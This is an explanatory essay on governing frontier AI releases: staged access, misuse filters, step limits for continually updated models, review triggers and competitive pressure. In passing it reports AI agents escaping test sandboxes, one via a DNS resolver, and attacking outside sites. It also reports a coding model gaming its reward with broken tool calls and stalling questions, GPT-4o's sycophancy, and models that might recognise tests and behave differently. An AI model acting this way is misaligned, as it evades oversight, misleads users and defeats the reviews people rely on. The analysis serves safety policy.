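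Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organizations could use it, and only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start in fixing them. Anthropic later gave about 150 more organizations access to the same model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

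Because Anthropic limited access to a group of partners, it could put fewer restrictions on how they used the model. It monitored their requests for signs of misuse but didn't block them, so that defenders could work freely. For a general release, it planned to block many of the same requests.

That general release came on June 9, nine weeks after the April announcement, when Anthropic launched one model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, went to a small group of trusted partners, and Fable 5 went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 for risky help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made this switch too sensitive at first, so some legitimate scientists also got the weaker model.

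The increase in capability available to the public therefore depended on the request. Fable 5 scored four points above Opus 4.8 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article by DeepLearning.AI. For a blocked hacking request, there was no increase, because Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. But anyone who found a way past the filter would reach the stronger model and get the full increase at once.

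Falling prices widen access too. Anthropic charged Mythos Preview's partners $125 per million output tokens, and it charges $40 for Mythos 5.2, which is a better model. With $10,000, a security team could buy 80 million output tokens at Mythos Preview's price and 250 million at Mythos 5.2's.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, presents the pause as a way to help safety and security measures keep up with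 development.

This pause is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining. It has no end date because it depends on the filters. It limits access but not capability, so Anthropic can continue training better models while the public keeps using the old ones.

Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Misuse filters matter most when people outside the company can use a model, while limits on internal use guard against what the model itself might do on the company's systems. Amodei draws the same distinction in his essay, where he writes that preventing misuse depends on safeguards, and that preventing loss of control depends on careful training and on developers' willingness to hold a model back.

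### Open weights can't be taken back

The US government restricted Fable 5 days after Anthropic released it, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Mythos 5 also became unavailable, and Anthropic restored it for some US organizations after the government lifted export controls. No government could have restricted access in this way if Anthropic had published the weights.

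The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, under a license that let anyone use and modify them. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, fully released a month earlier, so it added little to what the best models could do. But anyone could download R1 for free, while o1 was available only to paying customers. About a month later, the search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China, and the same method can remove a model's safety training.

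Moonshot, another Chinese developer, widened access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in two stages. It released the model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). During the 12 days in between, the company could still have decided not to publish the weights.

Moonshot also limited how much the model improved at one dangerous skill, hacking. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Someone with the weights and enough computing power could undo even that reduction by training the model on the missing material. For open weights, though, reducing the capability protects more durably than adding a filter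 that users can delete.

### Which risks grow with access

Misuse grows with the number of people who can use a model. A rough estimate is:

successful misusers = N × q × b

The expected number of misusers is the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who would use the model to do serious harm and by the share of those who get past the safeguards. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use the model this way. If 5,000 people at selected organizations can use it with no filter, the expected number of misusers is 0.05. If 100 million people can use it behind a filter that stops 99% of misusers, the number is 10. The filter would have to stop 99.995% of them to make general release as safe as restricted release. If the weights are published, and a million people have the equipment and skill to run them and can all remove the safeguards, the number is also 10.

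These figures are invented, and the formula leaves out how much damage each misuser can do. That damage depends on capability, so a larger increase in capability makes misuse worse even if access stays the same. A large increase in access can also make an older capability more dangerous.

Developers can lose control of a model even when the public has no access to it. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use, it judged the risk from misalignment to be very low but higher than for its previous models. In a separate risk report, Anthropic describes how a model could use its access inside an organization to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview to write a lot of code and generate data. The known escapes of 2026 also began inside companies. Johnson reports that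 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others got out of internal test environments over the summer.

Wider access can still add to this risk, because more copies of a misaligned model will be running and some customers will give those copies control of important systems.

How much society has to adapt depends mostly on access. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, though it scored about the same on benchmarks as models that developers had been using for months. Mythos Preview was a much larger advance, but most people's work stayed the same because they couldn't use it. Software maintainers were an exception, because they had to fix vulnerabilities the model found whether or not they had access to it.

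### When staged access can replace a smaller capability step

Limiting how much more capable each model is than the last helps prevent loss of control if reviewers examine each model, and it limits how much new harm each model makes possible. It wouldn't have slowed the launch of ChatGPT or the arrival of GPT-5 on the free plan, so it does little about sudden social change. Limiting how much access expands at each step reduces misuse and gives institutions time to adjust, but it does much less about a misaligned model inside the company.

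Staged access works best as a substitute for a smaller capability step when the main danger is what outsiders would do with a model, such as hacking. The developer can give the full capability to people who will use it for defense and a weaker version to everyone else. A smaller step would deny the full capability to both groups.

The stages have to be small enough to learn from. If each organization in Project Glasswing had 100 users, access grew from about 5,000 people to 20,000 and then, with Fable 5, to the general public. If 100 million people used Fable 5, that last stage was a 5,000-fold increase. If each stage allowed at most ten-fold growth, it would take five stages to get from 5,000 users to 100 million. In the earlier example, the first would-be misuser would probably appear at around 100,000 users, so the developer could test its filters against a handful of misusers before it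 faced a thousand.

Staged access also depends on the developer's lead over everyone else. If a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, the defenders' head start ends then, even if the original developer had planned a longer one. And if someone steals the weights, they can use the model without waiting for any of the stages.

Limiting who can use a model is no substitute for limiting what it can do when the dangers begin with internal use. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced its partners. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though Anthropic calculated that its overall progress less than doubled. Restricting public access did not slow that work or protect its results from theft. Westover also raises the danger of theft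 as an objection to rules that only block deployments.

A developer can also stage access for its own staff, as Anthropic did with the model whose internal deployment it delayed. It might let ten safety researchers use a new model first, then a hundred engineers, and only then let the model change important systems. This is a closer substitute for a smaller capability step, because it limits what a misaligned model can reach. But testers still have to run the model before anyone knows whether it is safe, and the summer's escapes happened during tests.

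## Step limits for models that are updated continuously

The step limits described so far mostly assume that a company finishes one model before it starts on the next. But companies increasingly improve their models through frequent updates, so it is unclear exactly where one generation ends and the next begins. A company could avoid a limit on the gain per generation by continuing to update the same model and never declaring a new one.

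Suppose a company must hold a full review whenever effective compute grows four-fold, the multiple in Anthropic's first safety policy, but compares each update only with the version just before it. If every update adds 5%, none comes near the trigger. The gains multiply, though:

total growth after n updates = 1.05^n

The total is 3.92-fold after 28 updates and 4.12-fold after 29, so a model updated weekly passes four-fold in less than seven months. After a year it has grown more than 12-fold without the company ever having to hold a review.

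The company therefore has to compare each update with the fully reviewed reference model. Smaller updates then only postpone the next review. With updates of 10%, the total increase passes four-fold at the 15th update, and with updates of 1%, it does so at the 140th.

Comparing the latest version with the reference model clearly shows gains that are too small to distinguish from noise between neighboring versions, just as it does for slow drift in behavior. The company has to keep a working copy of the reference model so that it can run new tests on both.

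### Five ways to change a model in use

Training is only one way to improve a model that people are already using.

| Change | Example | New weights? | Extra training compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning | The company retrains the model every week on recent conversations | Yes | Yes |
| Learning during use | The model adjusts its own weights as it works | Yes, perhaps differently for each customer | A little |
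| Stored memory | The model saves notes on what worked and reads them before its next task | No | No |
| New tools | The company connects the model to a program that runs code | No | No |
| More computation per answer | The model may reason ten times longer before it answers | No | No |

Memory, tools and longer reasoning can make a model more capable while its weights stay the same. A reviewer who recognizes models by a fingerprint of their weights, as in annawang's design for waiting periods, would see no change. So the company has to record the whole system that reviewers approved, including its tools, stored memory, standing instructions and computing time per answer. Reviewers should then test the updated system with everything its users get.

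If a model learns during use, separately for each of 10,000 customers, there are soon 10,000 versions, too many to review them all. Reviewers could test a sample, along with the versions that have changed most.

### Continual learning in late 2026

In continual learning, a model keeps learning from new experience after its main training. Some companies already retrain their models frequently, but models that change their own weights while in use are mostly still a research topic.

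In March 2026, the coding tool company Cursor described how it retrains its Composer model on interactions with real users and ships a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. At that pace, 29 updates take six days. The measured improvements were modest. For example, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, according to a summary by daily.dev. The model also learned to sometimes make broken requests to its tools to avoid a bad score, or ask needless questions to put off editing the code.

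Other systems learn without a separate release for each update. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that updates an agent's weights while customers use the agent through an ordinary chat interface. On the paper's test task, this agent forgot less and applied more of what it had learned to new situations than an agent that kept its experience in the prompt. *Learning on the Job* (2026) instead describes agents that learn from feedback without changing their weights.

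It isn't settled which approach works better. Three of the top four systems on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which tests whether AI systems improve over a sequence of related tasks, just kept earlier work in the prompt. But *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that prompt-based methods adapt quickly to each new stage and then do worse on later ones. Reinforcement learning handled changing facts best, but it was very sensitive to errors in the reward.

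Reviewers may also learn little about later updates from an early review. Each new update acts on weights that previous updates have altered, so the tenth can have side effects that the first didn't, even if the training method never changes. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trains a model on 20 facts, one at a time, and checks whether the earlier facts remain usable.

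Test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes "loss of certification" as a bigger drawback of continual learning than computing time. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, although one of the eight parts of its argument is still unresolved. If the method works, an approval tied to the file would still look valid after the model had changed.

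More ambitious systems may follow. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. New training often erases what a model already knew, a problem Sutton calls "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. In robotics, a team at New York University has developed a model that adapts to unexpected conditions while planning, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

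### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a routine update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI had already made five major updates to the model since its launch in May 2024, mostly to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the withdrawn update.

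The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal (a score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise). The new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so it probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

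The combined model did well on most of OpenAI's checks. Its results on automated tests of abilities and behavior were generally good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group given the new version with those of everyone else. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

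Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable numbers and launched the update. The company later said this was "the wrong call."

The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many soon reported that the model praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reports that it even supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly contradicted the company's own Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

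By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

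OpenAI then concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

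A capability limit would not have stopped this update, which was a small step in capability but greatly changed how the model treated people. OpenAI had expected the update to be so subtle that it didn't announce it, and its account doesn't mention any large gain in ability.

Faster updates would have made the fault harder to trace. OpenAI needed about four days to release the update, notice the problem and begin the rollback. A company that shipped a checkpoint every five hours would have released about 19 more in that time. It would then have had to work out which checkpoint introduced the fault, and rolling back to before it would also have undone any good changes made since.

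### The European Union's one-third threshold

EU law already has to distinguish a new model from a modified one. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations.

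The European Commission set a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable class of models. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls below the threshold.

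The one-third rule doesn't apply to the company that made the model. In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the original developer does to it afterwards is part of the same model. The law firm Orrick reads the rule the same way in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). OpenAI could therefore have updated GPT-4o every day for years without creating a new model in this sense. It would still have had to keep its documents up to date and, if the model was in the most capable class, continually assess and reduce its risks. But a step limit that used this definition would never apply to a developer's own updates.

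The rule for outsiders also has a gap, because it refers to "the modification" without specifying whether a series of modifications is counted together. A company that made four modifications, each using 30% of the original compute, would stay below the threshold every time, though the total would be 120%. Cursor is an example of an outside modifier, since it built its Composer 2.5 model on an open model from Moonshot.

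The Commission calls the threshold forward-looking and says that few modifications reach it now. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

### Change plans for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a rule closer to the reference-model approach. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) covers medical devices that the FDA has cleared for sale. A manufacturer can make many small changes without applying again, but each time it must compare the device with the version the FDA last cleared. Once the changes together could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must apply for a new clearance.

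The guidance also tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes individually and together, and to look for unintended effects. A change that only returns the software to its cleared specifications probably needs no new application. AI companies would need the same exception, because a step limit shouldn't delay a rollback to a reviewed version.

Applying for clearance again and again would be impractical for software that keeps learning, so the FDA lets manufacturers get a series of changes approved in advance. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

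- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with criteria that each change must meet;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

The FDA's August 2025 version keeps these parts. A plan can cover software that updates itself, and the FDA suggests limiting how far these updates may go. It also distinguishes changes that reach every device from local ones that adapt the software to one hospital or patient. The manufacturer can make any change the plan describes without a new application. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, the FDA can seize the product or get a court order to stop sales.

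When a manufacturer applies for FDA clearance by comparing its product with an earlier device, it must use the version of that device from before any changes were made under the device's plan. A modified version can serve as the baseline only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

An AI company could agree on a similar plan with its regulator. The plan might allow weekly retraining with the same kinds of data and reward signals, as long as each update passes a fixed set of tests and the model remains no more than twice as capable as the reference. It would not cover a new reward signal, so the GPT-4o update would have needed a separate review.

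General-purpose models fit such plans less well than medical software does. A program that looks for skin cancer has one intended use, and its manufacturer can test whether it still works well for it. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, and reinforcement learning on their reactions can change its behavior in ways no one would think to list. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, which would rule out much of what AI companies do in an update.

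### Four ways to decide when a review is due

A regulator could require a new full review after a certain gain in capability, amount of time, or amount of added training compute, or once the model behaves differently enough from the reference. The hypothetical weekly updates below show how the choice of trigger matters.

- An ordinary update raises capability by 5%, uses 1% as much training compute as the reference model took, and changes 0.5% of the answers on a fixed behavior test. A change counts only if it matters, as when the model praises a plan that the reference model warned against.
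- In week 12, a new reward signal changes 8% of the answers but adds no capability. The training uses the usual amount of compute.
- In week 20, a new tool raises capability by 50% without any training or change in behavior.

| A full review is due when | Week of first review | Capability by then, relative to the reference | Review before the week-12 update goes out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability passes 4× the reference | 23 | 4.2× | No |
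| 13 weeks have passed | 13 | 1.8× | No |
| Added training compute passes one third | 35 | 7.5× | No |
| More than 10% of answers differ | 12 | 1.7× | Yes |

Only the behavior test catches the week-12 update in time. The compute rule is the slowest, because the new tool doesn't count toward it and the harmful update counts the same as any other.

A company could evade the capability rule by testing the model without its tools, as it could under an index-based limit. In the example, leaving out the new tool would keep the measured gain below four-fold until week 31, when the real gain would be 6.2-fold. The company could also rush a "full review" to reset the count.

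The time rule is simple and hard to cheat because anyone can check the date. But it doesn't limit how much a model can improve between reviews. A company could save its best improvements and release them all the day after a review, then use the much stronger model for 13 weeks before anyone had to examine it.

Under a compute rule, companies would shift their efforts to whatever doesn't count. The EU's method excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, research that leads only to more efficient training, and the computation used to train a larger model from which the new one learns. It also allows a 30% margin of error, so a company could report 33% when the true figure was 43%.

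Companies could get around the behavior rule by training a model to give its old answers to the test questions but behave differently elsewhere. A model that recognized the test might do this without being told to. The rule can also miss a large gain in ability if the questions are so easy that both the old and new versions answer them correctly. Cursor says existing benchmarks don't capture some changes well, such as those in communication style, so regulators would probably need new tests and have to keep them secret.

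The capability, time and behavior rules have different enough weaknesses that a regulator could use all three and require a review as soon as any one is triggered. In the example, the behavior rule would require a review in week 12. If the company fixed the fault and the repaired model became the new reference, the time rule would require the next review in week 25, after a 2.7-fold gain.

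## What small steps cost a developer in competition

A company that sells AI has commercial reasons to take large capability steps, but customers also pay for frequent modest improvements, so keeping each step small need not put it far behind competitors. The full review after each step usually sets it back more, because rivals keep working while it waits.

### What a large leap earns and what frequent releases earn

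A clear lead attracts customers, staff and investors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic's position when it was ahead in September. It had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public while talking of a $30 trillion market. OpenAI had been in a weaker position after models from Google and Anthropic beat GPT-5 on some benchmarks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Delays Products Amid Competitive Pressure* reports that the company faced stronger competition and higher data center costs, and was struggling to keep its best staff.

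Large leaps also save computation if the developer trains each model from scratch. Getting to 16 times the reference model's effective compute by doublings takes runs of 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, or 30 in all, which is 88% more than a single run of 16. Four-fold steps take 4 + 16 = 20 units, or 25% more. In a long series where each run is r times the last, the extra cost approaches:

extra computation = 1 / (r − 1)

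Training every earlier model from scratch takes extra compute equal to about 100% of the final model's training compute if each model uses twice as much as the last, 33% if it uses four times as much, and 11% if it uses ten times as much. A developer that keeps training the same weights avoids most of this extra compute, but it still has to test, price and launch every model it sells.

However, small releases bring in money earlier. If each doubling adds $100 million a month to revenue, a company that releases one doubling per quarter earns an extra $1.8 billion before its fourth model appears in month 12, while a company that saves all four doublings for month 12 earns nothing extra until then. The first company also learns sooner what customers want, loses less if a training run goes wrong, and avoids dropping out of the rankings for a year.

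### How often the main developers release models

The table lists main releases by OpenAI and Anthropic from 2023 to 2026, and Google's first five Gemini generations.

| Developer | Main releases | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (December 2024), o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GPT-6 Astra (by September 2026) | 14, 7, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
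| Anthropic | Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Claude Fable 5 (June 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 8, 3, 8, 3, 6, 3, 4, 5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 (December 2023), 1.5 (February 2024), 2.0 (December 2024), 2.5 (March 2025), 3 (November 2025) | 2, 10, 3, 8 |

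Agentic Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026) gives the date for GPT-5.5. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (September 11, 2026) mentions the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Deciding what counts as a main release takes some judgment, and including minor updates would shorten every interval.

OpenAI has sped up its releases most clearly. It took 14 months to follow GPT-4 with another main release, and now puts one out about every four months. Anthropic's intervals have shortened only a little, and Google's show no trend. None of the three has gone a year without a main release since GPT-4o. A gap that long would have made it hard to compete, since the median leader on Epoch AI's index has stayed on top for only about seven weeks. Even a developer that releases every four months should expect to lose first place before its next model is ready.

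This supports the view that competition favors small public steps, but the dates don't show how much more capable each model was than the last. They also don't show whether anyone reviewed each model thoroughly before work began on the next, since a company can keep to a four-month schedule by reviewing less.

The disappointment over GPT-5, a small step up from o3, shows how a modest release can hurt a developer. But OpenAI had raised expectations by giving the model a new whole number. It gave later models decimals, as in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which lead people to expect less. If the disappointment came mostly from the name and the faulty launch, a developer can avoid much of it without taking larger steps.

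### Why bigger data centers push investors toward increments

Epoch AI argues that the growth of AI companies' computing power will soon slow, partly because larger projects take longer. It calls the time from planning a new model to deploying it the lead time. As a company spends more on computing power, it runs into slower kinds of construction:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
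|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each ten-fold increase in computing power adds about a year, though later in the same article it treats eight months as the main estimate and four as plausible. A doubling adds about 3.6 months (12 × log₁₀ 2) if a ten-fold increase adds a year, but only about 1.2 months if it adds four months.

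The estimate uses figures from mid-2025, when OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of computing power and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would push the date to about 2035.

Uncertain returns are the other reason for the slowdown. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer ten-fold increments to a single thousand-fold leap, so that they can see how each stage pays off before they fund the next. For example, a company whose lead time is now one year would need four years and 1,000 units of money to make a thousand-fold leap, with no product until the end. Three successive ten-fold stages would take two, three and four years. The last would finish in year nine, five years later than the leap, but the first would produce something to sell in year two. The total cost would be 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 units, only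 11% more. If the first product failed, the investors could stop, having lost 1% of what the leap would have cost.

So investors have a strong financial reason to avoid the largest leaps. But they examine revenue between stages, and nothing in their reasoning favors a two-fold step over a ten-fold one, which is huge by the standards of a safety rule.

Epoch AI also cautions that its argument applies to a company's total computing power, and less directly to the size of a training run. A company could still increase its training compute five-fold a year for a year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips. Long construction times might also make some steps larger. A company that waits three years for a data center has a strong reason to use all of it in one run once it opens, though the largest centers usually open one building at a time.

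Developers also have an engineering reason to take smaller steps, because they want to know how a new algorithm performs with more computation before they use it in a far larger run. They would take some intermediate steps even if no investor or regulator asked them to.

### The price of a review

The cost of reviews is easiest to see against a rival's position. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." Assume that a developer is three months ahead of a rival that holds no reviews, and that each of its own reviews takes a month whatever the size of the step. If all work on the next model stops during a review, the delay is:

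delay = number of steps × review time

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of a competitor and each step delays it by one month, whatever the step's size. If it takes a single 16-fold step, it loses one month and stays two months ahead. If it makes the same increase in four doublings, it loses four months and ends up a month behind.

The developer can avoid most of this delay by continuing to work during the reviews, as in the earlier checkpoint example. The next table assumes that one review in ten fails and wastes a month of work. The last review always causes a full month's delay, because the finished model can't go into use until it passes.

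| Plan for a 16-fold gain | Delay if work stops | Delay if work continues |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-fold step | 1 month | 1 month |
| Two four-fold steps | 2 months | 1.1 months |
| Four two-fold steps | 4 months | 1.3 months |
| Eight 1.4-fold steps | 8 months | 1.7 months |

With parallel review, taking four small steps instead of one large one delays a developer by about nine days, compared with three months without it. Parallel review saves less time if reviews fail often. If half of them failed, the delay would be 2.5 months.

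Parallel review works only if the step limit is larger than the gap between reviews, though. With a two-fold limit and a review at every doubling, a developer that kept training during the review would break the limit at once. With a four-fold limit and a review at every doubling, the run may continue to 4× while reviewers examine the checkpoint at 2×. If the checkpoint passes, it becomes the new reference model and the run may continue to 8×. In the 160-day run described earlier, going from 2× to 4× takes 20 days and each later doubling takes longer, so training never has to stop as long as every review takes less than 20 days.

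Parallel review doesn't help when the training itself is dangerous, as it can be during reinforcement learning. Training then has to wait for the review, even if the developer can move its staff and chips to other projects.

### A formal model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model how much safety competing developers will give up. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

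A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and doesn't mind who wins when e is 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of safety levels at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

The size of the leader's advantage matters most when every team knows every other team's capability. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, its safety level is:

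s = Δ / e (up to a maximum of 1)

With enmity (e) at 1 and a lead of 0.4, the leading team chooses a safety level of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. It would like to be safer, but then the second team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the risk drops to 20%.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and to five, with μ = 2 and e = 1.

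| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this example, the danger increases when there are more teams or when the teams have more information. Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions to both patterns, but in their model the danger is always lowest when the teams know nothing. A team has more reason to cut corners when it knows a rival is close behind than when it can't tell.

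The model contains a single race with no intermediate steps, so it can't directly show which step size is best. But stopping for a review is a precaution that takes time, and a leader can take such precautions only in proportion to its lead. By this logic, companies a few months apart will skimp on reviews, however valuable they believe reviews to be.

Reviews that delay a developer less would help a great deal. In the model, a high μ means that a team gains little by cutting precautions. Parallel review has a similar effect because skipping a review then saves hardly any time. With two teams that know each other's capabilities and e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 67% to 42%, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 23%.

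Frequent releases have two opposite effects on risk. Rivals learn from each release how close they are to one another, which usually raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But if no single step decides the race, losing one matters less, which resembles lower enmity. The researchers don't model a series of steps, so which effect is larger is an open question. They also assume that the winner takes everything, which is harsher than today's market, where several companies sell similar models.

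A longer lead may not always be safer. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a competition over time in which the leader can share technology with a rival that agrees to hold back. When the rewards are high, the two avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small.

### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI stopped training its best models twice in the summer and fall of 2026, first after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It also reported "great cost and delays" to research from the new security requirements. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after those two weeks, while smaller runs continued.

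The second pause followed an escape on September 20. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a DNS resolver, the service that looks up websites' addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced the pause five days later (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). It stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for outside developers kept running, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网 (2026, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*). OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one with more alignment training.

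OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). On October 23, the company said it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The second pause therefore lasted four weeks at most. In November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted by Constantin).

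They gave no figure for the competitive disadvantage. Together, the two pauses lasted up to six weeks, as long as Anthropic's later delay to pretraining. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a rival. The actual delay could be longer for the large run that stayed on hold and shorter for work that continued on smaller models.

Safeguards that stay in place after a pause keep using a developer's resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed for the work it covers. With the same number of chips, a job that used to take 100 days would take about 120. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't bill customers for the extra computation.

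Other evidence suggests that the first pause did OpenAI limited commercial harm. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, soon after the pause. That figure doesn't distinguish large experiments from small ones, and researchers who couldn't use the largest models may have run more small tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on August 7 that OpenAI was holding back its next flagship model. OpenAI released the model within five weeks, and demand was so strong that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan.

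Siddiqui treats OpenAI's talk of slowing down as something of a "pinkie promise" and points out that the company was short of computing power at the time. That shortage is one reason for skepticism, because a pause in training costs a company less when it can use the idle chips to serve paying customers. OpenAI hasn't said it used them this way.

Karpf is skeptical of Anthropic for a different reason. He is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast every company should move. An equal slowdown for all companies would hurt the leader less than its competitors, because it would tend to preserve their relative positions. A company that pauses alone gets no such benefit, so its pause is better evidence of sincerity than a call for everyone to slow down.

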